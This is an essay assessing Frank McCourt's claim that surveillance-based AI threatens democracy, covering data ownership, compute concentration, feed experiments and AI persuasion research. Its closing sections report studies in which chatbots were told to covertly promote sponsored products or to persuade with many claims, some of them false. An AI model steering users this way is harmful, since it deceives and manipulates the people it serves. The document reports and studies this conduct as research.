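# Frank McCourt's argument that AI built on surveillance platforms threatens democracy

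## Who McCourt is and what he argues

Frank H. McCourt Jr. is an American businessman who campaigns against the way large internet companies collect and use personal data. Since 2023 he has extended the campaign to generative AI, software such as ChatGPT that produces text, images or other content after training on large amounts of existing material. He argues that AI companies are carrying on the business model of social media with stronger tools, gathering data about people and using it to steer them. He says this gives the companies a power that democracy cannot check.

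McCourt's background is in construction and property. His family started its first company in Boston in 1893, and he is now executive chairman of its successor, McCourt Global. According to McCourt Global's *About Frank H. McCourt, Jr*, his projects range from Boston's Seaport district to large developments in Dallas, London and New York. He owned the Los Angeles Dodgers baseball team from 2004 to 2012, and he gave Georgetown University $200 million for the public policy school named after him. He campaigns through Project Liberty, to which he has committed about $500 million. Project Liberty dates its founding to 2019, while some reports say 2021. McCourt told the Boston radio station WBUR, in *A Boston billionaire says we need a new internet* (2024), that he approved the technical work in December 2019, and the nonprofit followed in 2021. Project Liberty's engineers develop the Decentralized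 Social Networking Protocol (DSNP), an open standard for keeping people's social connections and identity outside any one company. He and the journalist Michael Casey wrote *Our Biggest Fight* (March 2024), the fullest statement of his views on the internet.

His interest began while he owned the Dodgers, when he went through a public divorce, settled in 2011, and the team's fans turned on him online. He told Paolo Confino of Fortune, in *What billionaire Frank McCourt saw online changed his life* (2024), that he had expected the attention but not the venom, and that he had no way to defend himself. *Frank McCourt on the value of personal data* (2025), by the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman, records his remarks at an October 2025 conference, where he compared the experience to fighting a house fire with a garden hose while thousands of people threw petrol on the flames. By Zuckerman's account,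 McCourt first went to policymakers and decided only after founding the Georgetown school that the technology itself also had to change. His argument accordingly calls for different engineering, with law in a supporting role.

### The surveillance platform and digital feudalism

*Our Biggest Fight* criticises surveillance platforms, online services that record what their users do and earn money by predicting and influencing their behaviour, mostly through advertising. McCourt and Casey locate the problem in the applications people use, which a few companies came to control after the World Wide Web arrived in the 1990s. They do not object to the underlying cables and basic protocols that connect computers, which they describe as still more or less decentralised, as the designers intended in the 1970s.

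An excerpt from the book, published by Deseret News in 2024, describes the business as a loop, with Facebook as the main example. The company records what people type (even the emojis), what they buy, where their phones travel, which videos they watch and how they move a mouse. It builds a profile of each person from these records and uses past reactions to predict which words, pictures or sounds will hold that person's attention. Its engineers adjust the selection of posts accordingly. The last step is engagement ranking, which orders what a user sees by how likely it is to hold attention or draw a reaction. Longer visits bring in more advertising money and produce new reactions, which the company records, and the loop starts again with better data.

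Suppose a user lingers over a post about a quarrel at a school board meeting, and the company shows the user another quarrel. If the user lingers again, the company can predict more confidently that quarrels will hold their attention. If the user scrolls past, the company learns from that too, and can try a different quarrel or subject. This process doesn't require anyone at the company to have an opinion about school boards or to want people to quarrel over them.

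McCourt and Casey think that each turn of the loop makes the company better at changing what people do, as well as at predicting it. For this they draw on Shoshana Zuboff, the Harvard professor whose *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) traced the business model to Google in the early 2000s. They write that Facebook adopted and refined the model, which has since spread to almost every internet service. They also take from Zuboff the strongest claim in the excerpt, that the business deprives people of free will, without which neither democracy nor markets can work. They call the best-known scandal an outlier. In 2018, news broke that Cambridge Analytica, a British consulting firm, had collected Facebook users' data without their consent and used it to target political messages. McCourt and Casey worry more about the ordinary working of the feed, which influences how people see the world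 and react to events every day, with no outside firm involved.

McCourt gives little weight to the consent users give when they accept the terms of service. He asked Confino to imagine a company that offered free stamps for life in exchange for reading the customer's mail and putting cameras in every room of the house. Anyone would refuse, but he believes people accept the equivalent online because the terms are in fine print that nobody reads and because "data" sounds abstract. He sees data as closer to a person's identity, a "lived archive" of who someone is.

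The book calls the resulting relationship "digital feudalism". Its lords are Alphabet (the owner of Google), Meta (the owner of Facebook and Instagram), Amazon, Apple and Microsoft. The comparison is more about political standing than wealth. A medieval serf lived on a lord's land with the lord's permission and had no say in the rules. In the book's account, the American founders turned subjects into citizens, who choose their rulers and have rights that the rulers must respect. Platform users, in this view, have become subjects again. They live under rules written in software that outsiders cannot inspect, have no say in those rules, and hand over their data. Confino notes the similarity to "technofeudalism", the term used by the former Greek finance minister Yanis Varoufakis. McCourt's version relies mainly on the contrast between subject and citizen, which he used again in a long interview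 about AI in July 2024.

In the excerpt, the authors call the internet "the primary cause" of a pervasive unease in democratic societies. They list its effects as arguments that nobody can settle, toxic politics, rising youth suicide, falling trust in institutions, and even talk of secession in California and Texas. They argue that a society solves its problems by exchanging information that people can trust, and that it can no longer do so if the exchange is driven by engagement. In *The race to build a better internet*, Chuck Todd quotes their description of "a state of perpetual disagreement across the divide", with perpetual agreement inside each camp. They add that this benefits the platforms, since advertisers value audiences that stay and react.

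In McCourt's account, the "like" button played a large part. He says that once people could count likes and followers, they began to perform for them, and extreme behaviour attracted the most. Newspapers and television then reported whatever was popular online. He describes a moderate 70 per cent of the public hearing mainly from the 15 per cent at each extreme, though he says these figures are "not science" and only illustrative.

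### How AI entered the argument

A year after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, CNBC spoke to McCourt and several other technology executives for Arjun Kharpal's *A growing number of tech execs...* (2023). He said generative AI is "a fancy name for a more powerful usage of our data". He called it "centralized, autocratic surveillance technology", said he was against that, and predicted that the few companies already holding the data would win.

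McCourt explained his argument at more length in July 2024, in the second of two interviews with Matt Prewitt, a lawyer who heads the RadicalxChange Foundation. Prewitt opened RadicalxChange's *Frank McCourt* (2024) by asking whether AI continues the problems of social media, makes them worse, or changes their nature. McCourt answered that it continues them and makes them worse. He sees a "through line" that starts with the data people produce when they search, shop and socialise online, and when they use a television, car or refrigerator that keeps records. A few large companies collect this data, pool it and apply algorithms to it. Until recently they did so to predict how a person would react to a post or an advertisement. Now they also use the data to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which produce text by predicting one word at a time.

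Surveillance platforms predict a person's behaviour, while language models predict text. McCourt compares them mainly because of how the companies get their data and how few companies can use it, since a large model needs enormous amounts of data and computing power. He adds that the models depend on human data because they learn from human thought, preferences and emotions. He concludes that nobody should expect AI to repair the internet, because a stronger version of a flawed system will produce "better misinformation", better deepfakes and more confusion.

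Prewitt called AI a very powerful technology for manipulating people. He described two bad futures, one in which an autocratic government manipulates its subjects and another in which a handful of companies manipulate markets and consumers. McCourt agreed, but said corporate manipulation has already spread beyond markets into culture and politics. He also worried that the head of a platform might make a deal with a politician, giving the politician the platform's power to persuade the public.

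He does not oppose AI, which he called "pretty awesome" in the same conversation. He advised the internet's owners to do what engineers do when heavy use exposes flaws in a road or bridge, which is to redesign it before adding more load, in this case AI. The first change he wants is to give individuals ownership and control of their data.

In McCourt's statements of 2023 and 2024, the personal data at issue is mostly the data used to train AI models. By October 2025 he was also drawing a parallel based on the data that AI services collect from their users. "Don't think of AI and social differently," he told the conference that Zuckerman attended. He said that social media companies had exploited the social graph, the record of who is connected to whom, and that AI companies would do the same with AI context. This context is what a person has shared with an AI service, including past conversations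 and stored memories, and the service uses it to tailor its answers. The parallel with social media is closer here than in the comparison of training methods. A model can be trained on millions of strangers' web pages without any information about the person using it, but a service that stores a year of someone's questions has a profile of that person, as Facebook does, and can shape its replies to fit. McCourt thinks context should belong to the user, who could then take it to a competitor.

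McCourt extended his argument to AI agents in February 2026, in a POLITICO Europe article published on the eve of the Munich Security Conference, *Personal data is the new battleground for democracy*. AI agents are systems that carry out tasks for a user, such as buying, booking or sending messages. The article dates the start of the internet's decline to the like button and argues that AI has the same "underlying logic" of extracting more data, gaining more control and manipulating more deeply. McCourt sees agents as a greater risk because people give them permission to act, often with little supervision. His example is OpenClaw, an open-source assistant to which users grant sweeping permissions and which can deal directly with other agents. He fears real-world harm, coordinated manipulation by bad actors and a further loss of human control. The example fits the rest of his argument poorly,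 because OpenClaw is open-source, the article does not connect it to any of the big platforms, and the danger comes from what people delegate to it, regardless of who makes it.

The shift to AI agents is also why McCourt thinks the matter is urgent. In an interview at the Munich conference, GZERO Media's *Can we rebuild the Internet for democracy?* (2026), he described the move from a web of apps to a web of agents as a rare moment to rethink the internet's architecture. He had made a similar argument in October, saying that thirty years of entrenched technology are hard to shift and that it is easier to change direction while the technology is changing anyway. Project Liberty, which began as an attempt to rebuild social media, now describes its purpose as ensuring that AI "advances human flourishing".

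### Five premises and a conclusion

McCourt gave the shortest version of his argument at a conference in Washington in April 2026. He said that AI platforms are "surveillance-based, centralized, autocratic and exploitative", and that "democracy won't survive with this type of technology". Semafor reported the remarks in *Billionaire philanthropist warns US democracy 'won't survive' AI race* (2026). The words "this type" limit his claim to AI that companies build and run in a particular way, and he holds that they could build it differently. The steps of his argument follow, with the conclusion last.

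1. Surveillance platforms profit by extracting data from their users and steering what those users see and do.
2. This business has damaged public life. It rewards extreme behaviour over truth, and it has weakened people's ability to argue, compromise and trust their institutions.
3. Companies build and deploy AI on the same model. They train it on data that people never agreed to give, and they hold the context that users supply afterwards.
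4. AI makes the steering stronger and the power more concentrated. Fakes become more convincing, agents act on people's behalf, and only a few companies have the data and computing power to compete.
5. Such technology is incompatible with democracy. Self-government needs citizens who form their own judgements and have a say in the rules they live under, whereas people under constant surveillance and manipulation become subjects.
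6. The design of the technology must therefore change. McCourt assumes here that the present design was a choice: "It's just technology," he said in October 2025, and it works as it does because people designed it that way. He also thinks the change cannot wait until the systems are in general use. Nobody, he told the Washington audience, builds an airport and calls in the engineers once the planes are already crashing.

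## Personal data and concentrated power

In November 2023 McCourt told Kharpal that "basically five companies" had all the data. He didn't name them, though he probably meant the five lords of his book, published four months later. Because large language models need massive amounts of data, he predicted that "only these same platforms will prevail" unless something changed. Other people would "build small things on those big platforms", and whoever controlled the underlying data would win.

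AI companies draw on at least three stocks of data, which they use for different purposes and which different people control, but the forecast treats "the data" as a single stock.

### Public text, advertising profiles and AI context

Language models learn mostly from text that people have made public. Developers copy it from the web, filter it, and adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts the next word well. In *Gramsci's Nightmare*, Zuckerman (2025) describes C4, a widely used collection of text from hundreds of millions of web documents. Wikipedia is its second-largest source and the New York Times its fourth. Zuckerman's blog ranks 42,458th, with 400,000 tokens (words or fragments of words). Leading developers now disclose little about their training data, so C4 can indicate the type of text they use but not the exact contents of any current model's training data.

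In the data loop that McCourt and Casey describe, companies use behavioural profiles for advertising. A company that knows someone lingers over videos of kitchen renovations can sell that person's attention to a kitchen fitter. The same knowledge does very little to make an AI model more capable, for example at explaining photosynthesis or repairing a computer program, though a company could use profiles to tailor a chatbot's answers or place advertisements in them.

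AI context is used after training. The service stores past conversations, or notes on them, and adds the relevant parts to the model's input without changing the model's internal numbers. A user who once mentioned a nut allergy gets recipes without nuts because the input includes a line about the allergy. Context can later become training data if the terms of service allow it. *Alex Karp was right* (Fish, 2026) quotes an agreement in which OpenAI promises business customers that it won't train on their content unless they agree.

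In 2023 the big platforms had far more extensive profiles of people than other companies did. Public text was open to anyone who could pay to collect and process it, and few people had yet built up much personal context with any AI service.

### The forecast after three years

By late 2026, the leading models came from Google and two companies that began without a social network or a search engine, Anthropic and OpenAI. Meta trailed them despite having billions of users and one of the largest stores of social data in existence. Other things may be holding Meta back, but social data was evidently neither necessary to build a leading model nor enough for Meta to build one.

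The platforms' search for training data beyond what their users generate also counts against the forecast. Zuckerman (2025) notes in *AIxDemocracy* that Meta trained its models on pirated books and scientific papers from the online library LibGen. Meta would have had little reason to do so if its users' posts and clicks had been sufficient. Zuckerman (2026) writes in *Civic Information Architecture* that Amazon reportedly pays the New York Times as much as $25 million a year to use the newspaper's journalism in AI projects, and Amazon could not have gotten that journalism from its shopping records.

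McCourt was wrong about the mechanism and about Meta. He was closer to the truth about concentration, because large models also need more computing capacity than most companies can pay for. In *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (2026), the political scientist Allison Stanger reports that one AI laboratory has committed to buying $250 billion of services from a single cloud provider. She puts the largest cloud companies' expected spending on new infrastructure in 2026 at about $700 billion. Microsoft, Google and Amazon, three of McCourt's five lords, controlled about two-thirds of the cloud computing market in March 2024, according to Schneier in *How Public AI Can Strengthen Democracy*.

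The same three companies have also invested in the newcomers. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* lists Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, an additional $4 billion from Amazon for Anthropic in November 2024, and a further $1 billion from Google two months later. In *What if tech execs don't really need all these data centers?*, Sarah Myers West, who co-directs the institute, argues that AI doesn't inherently need such scale, that there are cheaper ways to build it, and that it is no accident the industry chose the expensive one while cloud companies dominated the laboratories. Anthropic and OpenAI are not small, but they took these investments and depend on larger companies for computing capacity, which makes McCourt's line about building on "those big platforms" more plausible.

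Ethan Zuckerman thinks the problem goes further than McCourt's comparison with social media suggests. In his notes on McCourt's October 2025 talk, Zuckerman agreed about AI context but called AI "far more centralizing than social media". He had argued in April that the AI systems anyone currently knows how to build need vast sets of data and enormous sets of machines, and that many of the companies with both are already huge. A group of friends can run a social media server on Mastodon, a network of independently run sites, and set its rules and pay its bills themselves, but they can't train a leading AI model. Zuckerman admits that he once expected the internet to flatten hierarchies, so he won't declare that AI must favour the rich.

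Cheaper hardware may reduce this concentration of power somewhat. Stanger describes a chip announced by Nvidia and Microsoft in May 2026 that can run a fairly powerful model on a home computer. She doubts that this will shift much power if the vendor still writes the agent's permissions and can revise them. She also notes that in April 2026 Anthropic withheld its most capable model from the public and offered it to about 50 vetted partners. Stanger allows that this may have been the responsible choice, but objects that a private firm made it alone. This example is harder for McCourt's argument to address, because people would have had no say in the decision even if they had owned all their personal data.

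### Ownership, portability and loyal agents

McCourt wants the law and the technology to treat personal data as belonging to the person it describes. He calls this a human right "and also a property right". People could then take their data elsewhere, including their social connections and AI context. He draws on his experience helping to build RCN, a telecommunications company that challenged the established telephone networks, where he found that people wouldn't switch because they couldn't keep their phone numbers. He wonders why people aren't equally angry about having to leave their social connections behind. As software moves from apps to agents, he has added the idea of an agent that works for its user. The possibility of "sovereign" agents acting as fiduciaries, who like trustees must legally put someone else's interests ahead of their own, came up in the GZERO Media interview.

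Others have reached parts of this programme independently. Stanger wants people to be able to move their context between AI companies, and uses McCourt's contrast between citizens, who can leave, and subjects, who can't. She also wants public libraries and other civic institutions to run their own AI systems. A full national network would cost $50 to $75 billion over five years, or about 2 per cent of what the industry now spends on infrastructure. Jameel Jaffer, of the Knight First Amendment Institute, spoke at the same October 2025 conference as McCourt. According to *Govern or Be Governed* (2025), on Zuckerman's blog, Jaffer said that data ownership and transparency would have a real effect on platforms, unlike repealing the law that shields them from liability for users' posts.

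Project Liberty has built DSNP, the social media part of the remedy. It records a user's identity and connections on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company keeps. Any app that follows the standard can read those records, so a user who leaves one app can find the same friends through another. McCourt said in October 2025 that 14 million people were using the technology, and acknowledged that this was small compared with the billions who use the internet. Other alternatives are also comparatively small. Zuckerman cites estimates that X has about 4.5 billion monthly visitors and that Bluesky, a rival built on a different open protocol, has 148 million.

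McCourt hoped to solve the adoption problem by buying TikTok. A US law passed in April 2024 required ByteDance, the app's Chinese owner, to sell its US business or face a ban. *A Popular Myth About Your Data Is That It's Very Valuable*, an October 2025 MediaPost column, recounts that McCourt and the investor Kevin O'Leary offered to buy TikTok without its recommendation algorithm and move some 170 million users onto Project Liberty's technology. McCourt said he had raised $20 billion. In January 2026 ByteDance announced a sale to other buyers, including Oracle, an Emirati investment fund and Michael Dell. McCourt had already said that TikTok was only an opportunity and never the goal. The plan was odd for a campaign about individual choice, since the new owner would have moved all those users at once.

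The campaign has done better in Utah. The state's Digital Choice Act passed its House by 64 votes to 1, according to Harvard's Ash Center, and Utah's governor signed it in March 2025. From July 2026, the Utah Code's *Data portability requirements* (2026) oblige social media services to give users a usable copy of their data, including their social graph, on request. The Utah Code's *Data interoperability requirements* (2026) also make companies provide an interface through which users can share a common set of data between services. Users also gain a right to have their data deleted, according to Project Liberty's *Why Utah's Digital Choice Act Will Reshape Social Media in America*. The Act covers only social media, but bills introduced in California and Virginia in 2026 would extend its principles to AI.

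McCourt has a stake in the outcome. Project Liberty, which he funds, supported the Utah bill, and TikTok's American users would have moved to his technology if his offer had won. A law that makes companies connect through open protocols creates demand for protocols like his. The Utah Code's *Utah Digital Choice Act* (2025) does limit what he could earn directly, because its definition of an open protocol excludes any that carries licensing fees or patent restrictions.

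### What happens when someone switches chatbots

*Is AI working for you (or are you working for it)?*, a 2026 Project Liberty newsletter, describes a way Anthropic offers to import the context a person has built up with another AI assistant. Stanger's claim that people can't take this context to a rival is therefore too strong. Suppose a woman has used ChatGPT for a year to plan meals, look for work and keep track of her father's medical appointments, and she now wants to use Claude. She can ask ChatGPT to write out everything it has stored about her and paste the answer into Claude's memory settings. Claude can then take account of her preferences, her job search and her father's appointments.

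She has moved a summary written by the service she is leaving. She would have to compare it with a year of conversations to find out what it omits. OpenAI keeps those conversations unless she deletes them. If it has already trained a model on any of them, deleting them won't undo the training, because what the model learned is spread through its internal numbers and nobody can return it.

There may be another layer of data that she never sees. Newer models reason at length before they answer, and the companies hide much of that reasoning. Fish, who runs a data company called Ditto, compares this to a consultant who fills a notebook with calculations from a client's confidential figures, hands over a one-sentence answer and keeps the notebook. He argues that OpenAI's business agreement gives customers ownership of their inputs and outputs but doesn't settle who owns the hidden reasoning. He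 doesn't show that OpenAI trains on that reasoning, and he benefits if customers worry about this, because his company sells software that runs without the cloud. But the gap he describes matters to McCourt's scheme, because a right to "my data" needs a rule about what a company has worked out from that data.

The comparison with phone numbers also fails here. An old carrier can no longer use a number once the customer has moved it to a new carrier, but after this woman takes her context to Claude, both OpenAI and Anthropic have it. Unless OpenAI deletes its copy, she is more exposed than before. Anthropic also decides how Claude behaves, what it costs and what its rules are, just as OpenAI did for ChatGPT.

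She can at least leave again, and companies have reason to care about that. Claude reached first place in the app store after the import feature appeared, though a simultaneous controversy over Anthropic's and OpenAI's government contracts probably helped. Project Liberty asks in the same newsletter whether people have really reclaimed any power if they only move from OpenAI to Anthropic, or from Anthropic to Google. It wants an alternative in which AI companies can't hold people's data hostage, with "clear boundaries between intelligence and data". Under such a design, the woman would keep her records in her own store and let a model read only what a task required, though she would still depend on somebody else's model to read them.

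### What one person's data is worth

McCourt told the October 2025 conference that moving ownership of data from companies to individuals "could be the largest redistribution of wealth in history, without taxes". To estimate the amount, the MediaPost column divided Meta's 2024 profit of $62.36 billion by its daily users and got $18.61 per user per year, about the price of one fast-food dinner. (The column prints 3.65 billion users, which would give $17.08. Its answer fits 3.35 billion.) The column argued that a year of Facebook and Instagram is a bargain at that price.

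Meta's profit is a low estimate of what users' attention and data bring in, because it is what remains after the company has paid its expenses. Advertising revenue is a closer measure. Meta reported about $196 billion of it for 2025 and 3.58 billion daily users in December, which comes to roughly $55 per person, or less than $5 a month. Users couldn't receive all of that either, because Meta has to pay for its computers and staff.

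McCourt spoke of wealth, however, and $55 is a yearly income. An asset that paid this amount at a 5 per cent return would be worth about $1,100 per person and nearly $4 trillion in total. With the column's profit figure instead of $55, the asset would be worth less than $400 per person. The total could therefore be enormous, even for Meta alone, but each person's share would not change many lives in a rich country. The amount also varies widely by country, since advertisers pay far more to reach an American than someone in a poor country. The average leaves out what other companies earn from the same person's data, any value the data has in AI products, and harms that have no price, which are McCourt's main concern.

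McCourt answers the claim that data has value only in bulk by saying that each person's data is worth something too, and that the valuations of technology companies prove it. The valuations don't quite prove this, because investors are also paying for software, data centres, brands and the fact that people's friends already use the platforms. A developer loses almost nothing when one person withdraws from a training set. The New York Times can get millions for its archive because it has a great deal of text in one place and can afford to sue.

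Owning their data also doesn't guarantee people a say in the terms of its use. A platform could ask every new user for a free, permanent licence to their data, in fine print much like the terms McCourt complains about now. They would still own the data, but would give up control over how the platform uses it when they signed up. McCourt would presumably answer that they could take their data to a company with better terms, but that depends on such a company existing.

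### Other people's data, and other people's behaviour

Much personal data describes more than one person. The woman's account of her father's appointments is his medical history as well as her AI context. A photograph may show five people, and a social graph consists of links between people. If each person owns their own data, it's unclear who may sell or move a record that belongs to several people, or whether one of them can refuse. Utah counts the social graph as the user's personal data, so one person's request to transfer data can send information about many others to a new company. One person's disclosures also help a company guess things about similar people who disclosed nothing, and no individual property right prevents that.

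McCourt's usual language makes this harder to see. In October 2025 he said, "Our data is our personhood, our digital DNA," but DNA is an awkward comparison because relatives share so much of it. His Project Liberty Institute has at least begun to look at collective arrangements, and is working with the Aapti Institute on data cooperatives in South East Asia, in which members manage data together. A cooperative could also bargain for people whose data is worth little on its own, though its members would still have to decide what to do about those who never joined.

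Kirkus Reviews raised a different doubt in its review of *Our Biggest Fight*, that people who own their data may not behave any better online. McCourt's account of the like button suggests he might respond that people behave badly because the design rewards them for it, and that a different design would reward something else. But that is an argument for changing the design, which ownership doesn't do by itself. Someone can fully own their data, keep their connections on DSNP, and use both to log in to an app that puts the angriest posts at the top.

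## Manipulation and polarization, from feeds to chatbots and agents

In the book excerpt that Deseret News published, McCourt and Casey blame the internet for toxic politics, armed guards at school board meetings and the fentanyl epidemic. They include fentanyl because, they say, dealers coordinate their supply routes over social media. McCourt seems to mean this literally. Axios quotes him warning of a digital feudalism that "will make the Middle Ages pale by comparison" and adding, "This is not hyperbole." He blames the political problems on engagement ranking, which he thinks keeps people angry with the other side and comfortable with their own. Researchers have tested this claim by changing what real users see.

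### Experiments on feeds

The largest tests took place around the 2020 US election, when academics working with Meta altered the feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), they replaced the ranked feed with one that put the newest posts first. People spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, but fewer uncivil posts on Facebook. Their attitudes and polarization didn't detectably change. In companion experiments, the researchers cut posts from like-minded sources or removed reshared posts, and attitudes again didn't detectably change, according to Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, an interview with Andy Guess, one of the researchers. Each Facebook experiment had about 23,000 participants,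 enough to detect fairly small effects.

None of those changes targeted hostile posts specifically. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did so in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, which Science published in 2025. They built a browser extension that intercepted participants' feeds on X and used a language model to check each political post for eight warning signs, such as hatred of the other party or support for undemocratic practices. Posts with at least four signs counted as hostile. For a week in the summer of 2024, the extension moved these posts down for some participants and added more of them for others, while control groups kept their usual feeds. Among the 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who finished, those who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and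 those who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. The researchers equate each shift to roughly three years of the long-term change in how American partisans feel about the other party.

That is good evidence that the order of posts can polarize people, but part of it doesn't fit McCourt's account well. In the 2024 version of their paper, Piccardi and colleagues report that people didn't use X measurably less when hostile posts appeared lower in their feeds. Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. X could perhaps have made its users a little less hostile with little harm to its business. This fits McCourt's view that the present design is a choice, but weakens his view that advertising revenue depends on hostility among users.

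X's own algorithm had a different effect, moving some users towards conservative opinions. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's ranked feed or its chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more conservative on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 25 per cent of them thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, against 20 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. How much people disliked the other party didn't change detectably. In a summary from the University of St.Gallen, the researchers suggest that deep political identities may take longer than a few weeks to shift.

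Turning the ranked feed off had no comparable effect. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off. This may also explain the 2020 results, because an experiment that switches off an algorithm after years of use may find no effect even if the algorithm had a large one at first. It is also a problem for McCourt's remedy, because users who take their connections to a new app will still be following those activists.

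X's feed moved people, on average, towards one political camp, whereas McCourt describes two camps drifting apart. The finding fits better with his other worry, that a platform owner can help a politician persuade people.

### Is the internet the primary cause?

All these experiments changed some people's feeds for weeks or months, while their friends, newspapers and politicians carried on as before. McCourt's account of the like button describes effects on a whole society, in which journalists report whatever is popular online and everyone acts to get likes. No experiment on individual feeds can rule out such effects.

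But McCourt's claim of a "primary cause" needs evidence. The economists Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro measured dislike between political parties in twelve rich democracies over four decades. It grew fastest in the United States and fell in six of the twelve. The internet and Facebook reached all twelve countries, so the differences between them must matter a good deal. The feed experiments support the much more modest claim that ranking is one cause among several and that its effect depends on what a platform promotes.

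Publishers Weekly's review of *Our Biggest Fight* (2024) called the book "run-of-the-mill" and found it "foggy" how control over personal data would produce the healthier internet that McCourt promises. Piccardi's experiment gives this doubt some support, because the team changed people's feelings by reordering posts, without changing who owned the data.

### Cambridge Analytica after the investigation

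Britain's data protection regulator found evidence against part of McCourt's best-known example of manipulation. In the excerpt, he says Cambridge Analytica fed Facebook users "microtargeted disinformation" to influence both the 2016 US presidential election and the Brexit vote. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), reviewed 700 terabytes of data and more than 300,000 documents. In her final account to Parliament in October 2020, the commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, found that the firm had taken no part in the referendum campaign beyond some early enquiries about data from UKIP, a party that wanted Britain to leave the EU. The Facebook data it bought concerned about 30 million American voters, so in her view nobody could have used it in the referendum.

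Denham was also unimpressed by the technology. The firm mostly used free, widely available software to predict people's personalities and politics. The predictions were probably much less accurate for people whose data wasn't used to build the models, and some of the firm's staff doubted their bosses' public claims. She suspected that some of the data had been used in the 2016 presidential campaign, but the digital evidence didn't show which data, or where.

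Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020) complained that the press had presented a letter of limited scope as a general acquittal, and that informed critics had never accused the firm of working with the Leave campaigns. But McCourt and Casey did name Brexit as one of the firm's goals, more than three years after the letter. The misuse of data was real. Silicon UK's *Cambridge Analytica Not Involved In Brexit Vote, Watchdog Concludes* recounts that the ICO fined Facebook £500,000 for it and the US Federal Trade Commission fined the company $5 billion. But nobody has shown that the targeting changed many minds. McCourt's argument doesn't depend on this example, which he himself calls an outlier, but the case is a reason not to infer a company's influence from the amount of data it holds.

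### Chatbots and the advertising model

A feed can only choose among existing posts. Take the woman who told ChatGPT about her meals, her job search and her father's medical appointments. If a social media platform guessed that she had an ageing parent, it could show her an advert for a care home. A chatbot could argue for that home using the money worries she had typed in the week before and answer each objection as she raised it, and an agent could book her father a place there.

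Whether a company would use her confidences this way depends partly on how it earns its money. Meta comes closest to McCourt's description. Since December 2025, in most countries, it has used people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the posts and adverts they see on Facebook and Instagram, though it says it excludes subjects such as health, religion and politics from ad targeting. OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, on its free and cheapest paid plans. It matches adverts to the subject of the conversation but says they don't affect the answers and that advertisers can't read the chats. Anthropic said the same month that it would keep Claude free of adverts.

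Companies also use the same conversations to train their models. OpenAI trains on consumers' chats unless they turn the setting off, and Anthropic introduced a similar setting in 2025. McCourt's premise that AI runs on the surveillance model is true of Meta. But OpenAI and Anthropic earn much of their money from subscriptions and business customers, so the premise is partly true of OpenAI and mostly a forecast for Anthropic.

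*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested what could happen if a company let advertisers influence its chatbot's answers. The researchers asked 2,012 regular readers to choose an ebook to keep and secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. With an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top, 22.4 per cent of people chose one, about what chance would produce. With a chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, the figure was only slightly higher, at 26.8 per cent. When the researchers told the chatbot to promote the sponsored books, it rose to 61.2 per cent.

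Only 22 per cent of those who talked to the promoting chatbot reported any bias. A "Sponsored" label and a warning beforehand reduced the share choosing sponsored books to 55.5 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. A chatbot instructed to hide its intentions persuaded fewer people, 40.7 per cent, but still far more than the search page did. Choosing the wrong ebook matters little, and people are easier to persuade when they have no strong preference. Even so, the result supports McCourt's suspicion of fine print, because disclosure had so little effect.

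### Does personal data make AI more persuasive?

McCourt thinks AI's power to persuade comes from personal data, so an AI system with data about a person should persuade that person better than one without it. His argument depends on this difference as well as on chatbots being persuasive in general.

The experiment people cite most often for this is Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They had 900 people debate subjects such as school uniforms with either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. Some opponents received six facts about the participant, including age, education and political affiliation. The odds of ending up in closer agreement with the opponent were 81 per cent higher for participants who debated an informed GPT-4 than for those who debated an uninformed human. Without the facts, GPT-4 wasn't clearly more persuasive than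 a human.

The experiment was too small to establish whether the facts made GPT-4 more persuasive. The researchers originally concluded that they did, but in September 2026 they published a correction, *Author Correction: On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, because they had miscalculated the direct comparison between GPT-4 with the facts and GPT-4 without them. The corrected odds are still 49 per cent higher with the facts, but the margin of error runs from slightly lower to more than twice as high.

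A much larger study suggests that tailoring arguments to individuals has a small effect. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. They tried giving the models people's existing opinions and reasons, and in some versions nine further facts, such as age and party. On average, this added 0.43 percentage points to the change in people's agreement, compared with a total change of about 9 points in a typical conversation. Other methods added much more. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by as much as 51 per cent, and telling it to argue with facts and evidence increased the effect by 27 per cent.

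The claims were often wrong. When one version of GPT-4o was instructed to use information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent otherwise.

Quantity also matters when AI competes with experts. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, let them choose the issues, paid them to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than they did. It wrote replies of nearly 300 words in under a second, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write about 50. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far opinions moved, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

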